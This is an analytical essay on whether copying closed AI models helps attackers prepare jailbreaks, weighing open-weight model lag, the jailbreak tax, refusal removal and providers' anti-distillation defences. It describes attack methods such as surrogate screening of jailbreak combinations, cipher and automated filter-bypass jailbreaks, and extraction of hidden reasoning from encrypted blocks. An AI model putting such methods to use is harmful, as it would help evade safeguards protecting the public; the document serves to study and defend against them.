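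The copy learned Meditron's way of answering medical questions but became less safe. It gave harmful answers to 43 of 50 handwritten adversarial prompts (86%), compared with 33 (66%) for Meditron and 23 (46%) for the Llama model before training. The training examples contained only successful answers to harmless questions, so the copy had no refusals to learn from.

This would make the copy a poor model for practising jailbreaks. An attacker's prompts could succeed on the copy but fail on Meditron, since attacks usually transfer poorly from a weakly defended model to a stronger one. To make the copy useful for practice, the attacker would have to preserve or rebuild its refusals, as Angell and colleagues did with their student models. Jahan and Sun set out to measure how faithful and safe the copy was, not whether attacks prepared on it work on Meditron.

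Direct queries would have worked well for an attacker here, since Meditron itself gave harmful answers to two-thirds of the adversarial prompts. They would be less effective against a specialised service with strong safeguards, so making a copy of that service's model could be worthwhile.

### Reliable answers to many requests

Someone trying to build a weapon would have many questions, so one answer obtained by luck would help little. This is why Anthropic and FAR.AI look for universal jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, also considers breadth in a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scheme scores how widely a jailbreak works separately from how easy it is to find, and a jailbreak that works for only one action or target gets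 zero for scope.

An attacker needs many attempts to confirm that a jailbreak works reliably. In Timm and colleagues' cost estimate, the attacker tries each combination of techniques on eight requests in a domain, then tests the promising ones on about 100 requests. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random combinations worked, so the attacker would have to try about 55 on average to find one. Screening 55 combinations in five domains means sending over 2,000 harmful requests to the service.

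An attacker could do most of this screening on a surrogate if the combinations rank in roughly the same order there as on the target. Some techniques in FAR.AI's tests raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, and an attacker could probably identify these on any reasonably well-defended open-weight model. Other techniques helped only on one model or in one domain, and a surrogate that resembles the target would help him sort those. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that distillation helped identify which existing jailbreaks would transfer.

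Direct queries costing a few hundred dollars produced a confirmed jailbreak in most domains on the two weaker models, so a surrogate would have saved the attacker little. The random search found no combinations that worked on the two stronger models. A surrogate that only ranked these combinations would have been useless, and the attacker would have needed one good enough to help develop new attacks.

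### Accounts that won't last

An attacker who expects to lose their account after a few suspicious queries has reason to prepare offline. They can do that with any open-weight model, but a copy of the target could improve their chances in the few attempts they get.

Published tests of safeguards mostly omit account bans. The testers of Anthropic's newest classifiers made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. A customer sending weapons questions at that rate would be easy to notice. A service that reviews flagged exchanges and closes accounts should therefore be harder to attack than these tests suggest. How much harder depends on how quickly the provider acts and how easily an attacker can open new accounts.

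An attacker can copy the model itself with little risk to his account, because harmless requests can be enough, as they were in Angell and colleagues' experiment. But the answers to those requests reveal almost nothing about a filter that lets nearly all harmless requests through. An attacker who most needs to avoid suspicion can therefore copy the model, the part of the defence for which he already has rough substitutes, but to copy the filter, he would have to send the suspicious requests he is trying to avoid.

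*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the likely sequence as a race in which an attacker who meets refusals tries several models and either finds a weak one, gives up or draws enough attention to be caught. He would persist with a well-defended service only if it could do something that the weaker ones can't. If the weaker models are good enough for his purpose, he has little use for even an excellent copy of the stronger one to practise on.

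### Screening inputs with small open models

Defenders can also use transfer. If a jailbreak written for one model tends to work on others, a provider can first run a suspect input through small open-weight models and see whether they produce something harmful. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, published in May 2026, tests this idea by having small models generate several draft answers. An existing safety classifier then checks the drafts and the prompt together before the large model responds.

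The researchers used three automated attack methods to generate 30,000 jailbreak prompts for three large open models, then gave the prompts to six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. The jailbreaks did not always work on the small models. But the share of unsafe drafts differed enough between malicious and harmless prompts to be a useful signal, so the system collects several drafts for each prompt.

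For two of the attack methods, the system's rate of missed jailbreaks was on average 32.4% lower than that of Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt alone. It was on average 17.4% lower than that of Llama Guard 2 reading the prompt and the large model's finished answer, but the standard deviation was 44.7 points, so the system almost certainly did worse in some settings. It handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as both Llama Guard 2 setups, and took 97% less time than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took to answer.

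This defence should work best against attacks that exploit weaknesses common to many models. An attack that exploits a peculiarity of the target might not affect the small models, and so might pass the screen. If providers widely adopted this screening, attackers would have more reason to want a surrogate of the specific target. Attackers could also download the small models and test their inputs on them first, unless the provider keeps its choice of models secret or trains its own.

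## If open-weight models can be stripped of safeguards, what do a closed model's safeguards protect?

An attacker who jailbreaks a closed model usually wants help with a task, such as writing code to break into a network. If an open-weight model can help as well, he can download it, remove its refusals and ask it instead. He then has no reason to jailbreak the closed model and no use for a surrogate. If this substitution argument is right, a closed model's safeguards mainly restrict access to abilities that open-weight models lack, and they stop mattering for an ability once an open-weight model has it.

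The argument doesn't cover attackers who want to interfere with a particular system, such as an assistant that reads a company's email. They have to defeat the model the company uses, so a downloaded model can only help them practise.

It also assumes that people who could switch to an open-weight model will, but some don't. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, but it could not have seen this activity if the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

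### Removing an open model's refusals

A common way to strip safeguards is abliteration, which alters the weights to remove the refusal direction that Ball and colleagues measured. CBS News searched for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found more than 8,000 models. Many are probably variants of the same few models, but an attacker needs only one that works. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone, and say that removing safeguards takes little expertise or money.

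Some recent open-weight models hardly need their safeguards stripped before they will help with hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of two such models on hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, helped with offensive hacking without objecting.

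Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. Developers can try to erase dangerous knowledge before release, but Özcan and colleagues note that, according to critics, these methods either damage useful abilities or are easy to undo. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Evaluating the substitution argument requires this kind of test, because an attacker will use the altered model, not the released one.

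### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The method favours open-weight models because it counts them as having caught up if they score higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the gap would be six months.

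*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer general estimate, based on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it is smallest on release day.

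AISI measured hacking ability separately. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, using Epoch's index of cyber ability.

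| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Ability | Leading open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | Several, averaged over five months | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

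The general gap between open-weight and closed models can be a poor guide to a dangerous ability because it averages over tasks that open-weight models do well and badly. Their performance varies widely even within hacking. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* (2026) describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Claude at spotting one common type of flaw, with an F1 score of 39% against 37%. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said that no open-weight model came close to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits (code that takes advantage of them). Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on exploits.

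Open-weight models have since made progress on exploits too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A published fix shows where the flaw is, so exploiting it is easier than finding and exploiting an unknown one.

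Public tests probably make the gap look too small. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. It also notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, which no public index can include.

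Other errors would make open-weight models look weaker than they are. The LessWrong analysis warns that companies hosting these models may run them badly, which would lower the models' scores. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Dennison's team found that the software around a model, which directs it to the right parts of a program, mattered more than the choice of model. A skilled attacker could therefore close some of the gap without a better model.

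A few months' lag may also not matter if the open-weight model is already good enough for the attacker's purpose. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Russian site The Geek, describes tests by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, against 81% for an OpenAI model that only trusted partners can use. If this secondhand account is accurate, restricting the OpenAI model does little to limit attacks of that kind, even if it does a lot to limit exploits.

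### How much ability survives a jailbreak?

A jailbreak can make a model worse at the task, and researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If *C* is the closed model's ability at the attacker's task, *O* the open-weight model's, and *t* the share of ability that the jailbreak destroys, jailbreaking the closed model gives him more only if

(1 − *t*)*C* > *O*.

With a tax of a third, the closed model is the better choice for an attacker only if the open-weight model has less than two-thirds of the closed model's ability, while with a tax of 2%, almost any lead is enough. Early findings on the tax therefore suggested that it gave closed models some protection even after their safeguards failed, since the attacker might end up with a model no better than one they could download for free.

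Nikolić, Sun and colleagues named the tax in 2025. They tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, and was largest when another language model rewrote the request. Fine-tuning away the refusals caused almost no loss. Anyone with an open-weight model can use that method freely, so it is reasonable to leave *O* untaxed. The two attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers that lowered Claude Opus 4's science scores also carried a heavy tax.

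Newer models lose much less of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and two colleagues at Anthropic (2026), tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers used five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology, so that a wrong answer would reflect lost ability rather than a refusal. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could, lost 7.7%.

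Much of the difference comes from ciphers. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 encode the request to hide it from the safeguards, so the model has to decode it before it can answer. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. Across all the models, the loss was also larger on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on those that needed the least (12.0%).

These averages include many jailbreaks that current filters would stop. An attacker cares about the ones that get through, so Zhu and colleagues also sent 25 harmful biology prompts to the three Claude models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers.

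| Type of jailbreak | Exchanges the filter let through | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92% to 100% | Less than 5% |
| The closest competitor, written by hand | 84% on two of the three models | 10% to 14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52% to 92% | About a third |
| Most others | Close to none | Varied |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) is an automated search for text that gets a request past the filter when placed before it. The model can ignore this text and answer the request normally. This is the strongest attack in the study, and it needs neither a downloaded surrogate nor a copy because it works by querying the service. The filter results may slightly overstate how well it and the other attacks work, because an exchange could count as getting through even if the model itself refused.

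The capability lost to jailbreaking can be compared roughly with the open-weight lag. With an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 scored within a few points of an unjailbroken Opus 4.5 on four of the five question sets. Anthropic released the two models about ten weeks apart, so the jailbreak set the attacker back by roughly ten weeks of progress. The true figure is probably higher, because Opus 4.6 was reasoning at maximum effort and Opus 4.5 was not. Open-weight models were about four months behind closed models at the time. A jailbroken closed model was therefore probably still slightly better than the best open-weight model, and with the best jailbreak the attacker kept nearly all of the closed model's lead.

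That conclusion may not extend to long tasks. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on a multi-step task, averaged over some of the jailbreaks. A loss that large could easily make an open-weight model the better choice for an attacker, and serious hacking usually takes many steps. They also studied only Claude models. Still, they are right to advise developers not to count on a jailbreak making a model much less useful. A closed model's safeguards have more to protect when jailbreaks reduce its performance less.

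### What it takes to use an open-weight model

The best open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer. One of Alibaba's has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), an article on the Japanese trade site @IT that summarizes a report by the analyst firm RedMonk. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take 2,400 gigabytes, while a top consumer graphics card holds about 32. RedMonk also considers it unrealistic to run Kimi K3 at home.

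Smaller models take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within a year. An attacker who uses only his own hardware may therefore face a lag of up to a year, compared with four to seven months for one who rents servers.

Renting an open-weight model is cheap. AISI put the price of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A more serious obstacle than price is the loss of some privacy when an attacker pays a company to host the model. The host can filter requests, keep records and close accounts, much as the provider of a closed model can. But the attacker can choose among many hosts, some of which promise to keep no data. He can also rent bare machines and install a stripped model himself, which takes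 more skill but leaves no filter in place.

An attacker's skill limits what he can do with either kind of model. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that the Firefox exploit works only if the attacker also sets up a website and gets people to visit it. @IT reports an argument that biological and nuclear weapons present far greater practical barriers than software attacks. Such barriers reduce the danger from both open and closed models, so they don't determine which one an attacker will choose. That choice depends on hosting and hardware, which give closed models' safeguards some value even for abilities that open-weight models already have.

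### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to organise such comparisons in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that the danger of releasing a model's weights should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing tools, including closed models and web searches. An assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
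2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of added risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not shown how much risk open models added.

The same steps can be used in reverse to ask how much harm a closed model's safeguards prevent when everyone already has the open-weight models. For criminals who want to write exploits, the existing risk includes everything they can do with a stripped GLM-5.3, and the existing defences include security updates. A stronger closed model's safeguards add protection only against the exploits it could write and GLM-5.3 could not. How much that protection helps depends on whether software makers can use the extra time to find and fix the flaws.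 The answer could be very different for biological weapons, because the human body's weaknesses can't be patched like software. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

The cyber case was partly tested in autumn 2026. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos in April but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability, and the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals. Lambert believes that GLM-5.3 later reached the same level. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence of new harm and wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities then surged in what some people called "Black October". By the end of that month, he still held most of his view but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

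This episode supports only a weak conclusion. A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, and both closed and open-weight models were available to everyone looking for flaws. Defenders had also had months to prepare since April. A quiet autumn may mean that the delay worked, so it would not show that a release in April would have been harmless.

### Delay as the thing protected

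AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time", because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability today and open-weight models will match it in four months. If the closed model's safeguards hold, they delay misuse by about four months. If another developer copies the closed model's answers and cuts the lag to three months, the public loses one month, or a quarter of the delay.

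The fraction depends on the assumptions. In the table, the saving from copying stays at one month, an invented figure, while the other assumptions change.

| Assumption | Delay without copying | Delay with copying | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models catch up in 4 months | 4 months | 3 months | 25% |
| They catch up in 7 months | 7 months | 6 months | 14% |
| They catch up in 4 months, but half the attackers jailbreak the closed model at once | 2 months on average | 1.5 months on average | 25% |
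| The attacker waits a year for a model that runs at home | 12 months | 11 months | 8% |

In the third row, weak safeguards have already halved the delay, so copying can shorten it by only half a month. A provider in that position would protect the public more by fixing its safeguards than by preventing copies. If every serious attacker had Boundary Point Jailbreaking or something like it, copying would have almost no delay left to shorten.

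Losing one month of a four-month delay may also do more or less than a quarter of the harm of losing all four, depending on how long defenders need. If software makers need three and a half months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, a four-month delay is enough, but a three-month delay leaves them exposed. If they need two months, either delay is enough. Abilities also tend to develop gradually, so attackers may benefit from a weaker open-weight model well before open-weight models match the closed one.

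The example also assumes that copying passes on the dangerous ability along with the ordinary ones. If copying does speed up open-weight models, the measured four-month lag already reflects it. Without copying, the lag might have been five or six months, so starting from four months would understate how much delay the public has lost.

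## What do anti-extraction measures prevent, and how well do they work?

Extraction resistance can preserve some of that delay only if it works against the people who do the copying. Providers say these are mostly companies that use thousands of accounts to collect training data, and providers have designed most of their recent measures to stop them. Someone who only wants a surrogate for preparing jailbreaks needs much less from the target, so a measure that stops a large campaign may barely hinder them.

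### The campaigns, as their accusers describe them

The largest figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). The companies mainly sought Claude's skill at coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks. Anthropic says it identified them from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include it.

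Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to that model. A provider that wants to keep a new ability to itself for a few months therefore needs working defences on release day.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites another campaign, in which Google counted over 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting a model's reasoning. Google did not say who was behind it. The report also quotes Lambert's estimate that the exchanges with Claude came to 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words). DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune its R1 model, and CNAS says the extracted data would exceed this "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among the three companies.

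That comparison is weaker than it sounds. A third of the total would be 8 to 21 times the R1 figure, and the companies' shares were far from equal. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than it used for R1.

OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, when it told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to distil its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). A later campaign targeted protected reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that these requests were "not necessarily successful". The wider cluster had more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI shut it down by 28 July, according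 to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether a single organisation ran the whole operation.

In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In October it also accused Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but news reports differ on whether the accusation was of attempted or successful extraction. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says Z.ai attempted to distil Claude's abilities while developing GLM-5.3, whereas The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* says it extracted hacking abilities from leading American models.

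In July, before either company published its September accusations, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. Chinese officials told American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Outsiders can't easily check the accusations because the accusers, which compete with the companies they accuse, hold the records.

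### Withholding token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. A student trained on these probabilities learns more from each query than one trained on the text alone, because it also learns how likely the other tokens were.

In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the probabilities could also reveal some of a model's weights. The last layer of a language model computes the logits by multiplying the representation *φ*, a list of *h* numbers, by a matrix *W* with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every list of logits is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns of *W*. Because *h* is usually only a few thousand and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, anyone who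 collects more than *h* lists of logits can learn *h*, which providers often keep secret, by counting how many of the lists are linearly independent.

The same lists give *W* itself, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix *G*, because *Wφ* = (*WG*)(*G*<sup>−1</sup>*φ*). Gupta and colleagues used this same ambiguity to show that two networks can give identical outputs from different representations.

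OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers combined these features to reconstruct the full lists of probabilities. They recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 and found that *h* was 1,024 in one and 2,048 in the other. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers informed them.

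The last layer is a small part of a model and cannot run without the rest, so this attack could not produce a working copy. Limiting the probabilities that users can see makes the attack harder and distillation less efficient, but a copier can still train on the model's text output. Tramèr and colleagues had already found with small models that withholding confidence values could increase the number of queries needed for a close copy by a factor of up to 100, but did not prevent one.

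Withholding probabilities also hinders some direct query attacks, because a refusal looks much the same whether an attempt was hopeless or nearly worked. Suppose a change to the input raises the chance that the answer opens with a compliant word from 0.01% to 0.1%. The model will almost certainly still refuse, but an attacker who sees the probabilities can tell that the change helped and build on it. Without them, the attacker needs some other signal. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that got past Anthropic's filters, uses only whether the filter blocked each request, so withholding probabilities slows such searches but can't rule them out.

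### Hiding the reasoning

Providers that hide a model's reasoning often show customers a summary instead. The full reasoning can contain information that the answer omits, which makes it valuable training data.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, tests how much hacking ability a student model gains from a teacher model's full reasoning, beyond what it gains from the output customers can already see. OpenAI started each training run from the same pretrained model and used the teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student learned from the teacher's final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use, while the other had access to the exact reasoning. After this first stage, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on tests of cyber ability.

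OpenAI then gave the students reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its successes shape further training. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact reasoning now led only at the largest amount of computing tested, and the other student did better at smaller amounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", meaning when the model could do more computing for each answer, but doesn't mention the reversal at lower ones.

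Reinforcement learning may let a student develop effective reasoning of its own, making it less dependent on the teacher's. The teacher's exact reasoning still helped at large computing budgets, which a well-funded attacker would probably use. OpenAI's conclusion that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking ability is therefore reasonable, but the benefit could be small against someone who can afford further training and runs the copy with little compute. Both students also learned from the teacher, so the experiment measures how much a copier loses when the reasoning is hidden but everything else is available.

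*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models gained some ability from the reasoning summaries that commercial models provide. It also describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from answers and summaries. The reconstruction can be useful for training even if it doesn't match the hidden reasoning.

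A copier can also ask for reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists other approaches, such as having a model correct a piece of reasoning or explain how it grades an answer. It notes that people also use all these methods legitimately, so a provider can't block every request for an explanation without making its product worse.

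### Binding hidden reasoning to its conversation

In a long conversation, a model needs access to its earlier reasoning. Providers often send this reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next message. The model can read the encrypted reasoning even though the customer can't, and some people trying to copy a model exploited this by getting it to write the reasoning out.

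In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August paper described by Tom's Hardware, researchers gave encrypted reasoning from a leading model to a weaker one, which wrote it out in plain text. The paper showed that this weakness affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attacks stopped working after the providers acknowledged the report. Anthropic says Moonshot had used a related method, saving Claude's encrypted reasoning and getting Claude to reveal it in new sessions. Neither attack required breaking the encryption.

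Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how the company now prevents this. Its service checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the service returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed and the model answer without it. On four models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created a block or a linked account can use it, so a copier can't move saved blocks to new accounts after a ban. OpenAI similarly ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and has stopped its older, less protected models from reading these models' reasoning.

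Anthropic's check on edited conversations covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1 and the three 5.5 models, it covers only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but exempting older accounts makes them more valuable to people trying to copy the models. The check also creates work for legitimate developers whose software shortens or rewrites the earlier parts of long conversations.

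Unlike a classifier, this check doesn't rely on guessing what the customer intends, and rewording a request won't get past it. But it protects reasoning only when someone tries to reuse it in a different setting, so providers need other measures to protect the reasoning behind the current answer.

### Classifiers for extraction attempts

OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. It also runs classifiers on inputs and outputs, including the data a model passes to other tools. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier that it calls roughly as robust as the ones that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons. Anthropic says it fixed the weaknesses that internal and external testers found when they tried to get around the classifier, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

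Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. But if extraction attempts are rare, many of the requests it blocks could still be legitimate. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 extraction attempts and the classifier catches them all. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also block about 1,000 legitimate requests, so about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that legitimate users may have to pay too.

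These classifiers can recognise a request for hidden reasoning, but someone who copies a model by collecting its ordinary answers may never make one. In February, Anthropic published an example of the kind of prompt it had seen in copying campaigns, which asked for a data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt, and it became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

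### Rate limits and account bans

A per-account limit won't catch a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. The averages below are the reported number of requests divided by the reported number of accounts or users.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on Claude | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests to Claude, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
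| Extraction of OpenAI's reasoning, over two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | Fewer than 4 |

Many ordinary customers send more requests than this, so providers look for signs that accounts are connected. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

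Copiers can replace banned accounts, though. In countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, companies resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account they lose. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. Bans still make a campaign more expensive, especially if the provider also checks identities at sign-up, but the number of bans is a poor measure of how much data the copiers got first.

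Providers also can't see all the traffic to their models. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with model developers. CNAS warns that if a campaign is spread over several such services, each company may see only a fragment of the evidence. Copiers can also avoid querying the model themselves. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models. Those conversations came from legitimate accounts, so banning fraudulent accounts would not have prevented the sale.

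### How much extraction has fallen

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" that its new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times describes the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning tokens. That range is wide, since a copier who used to get a billion reasoning tokens would now get somewhere between 10 million and 100 million.

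Anthropic measured this fall itself, on its own platform. KultureGeek notes that no independent auditor has confirmed it and that copiers may have turned to other providers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so if some copiers have switched to methods it can't detect, the true fall is smaller than reported. According to Clubic, Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long its defences will hold against new techniques.

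In an internal evaluation, OpenAI measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how much data was lost. Six attacker models tried to extract protected reasoning, adapting their attempts to the responses. Their average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The model changed along with the safeguards, so the test can't show how much each measure contributed.

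The rate for earlier reasoning fell by a factor of 270 and the rate for current reasoning by a factor of about 25. We would expect this pattern if binding reasoning to its conversation caused much of the reduction. Binding can stop a model from reading old reasoning, but the model must read its current reasoning to answer.

Success rates this low hinder copying more than they would hinder jailbreaking. If the 16,000 extraction requests that OpenAI logged in July had succeeded at the average rates from the test of earlier reasoning, the campaign would have collected about 8,600 pieces of reasoning at 54.0% and about 32 at 0.2%. Those 32 successes might satisfy someone looking for a single working jailbreak, but they would give a company very little training data. However, human attackers may do better than the six automated ones in the test, and OpenAI was testing its own defences.

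### Altering outputs to spoil them as training data

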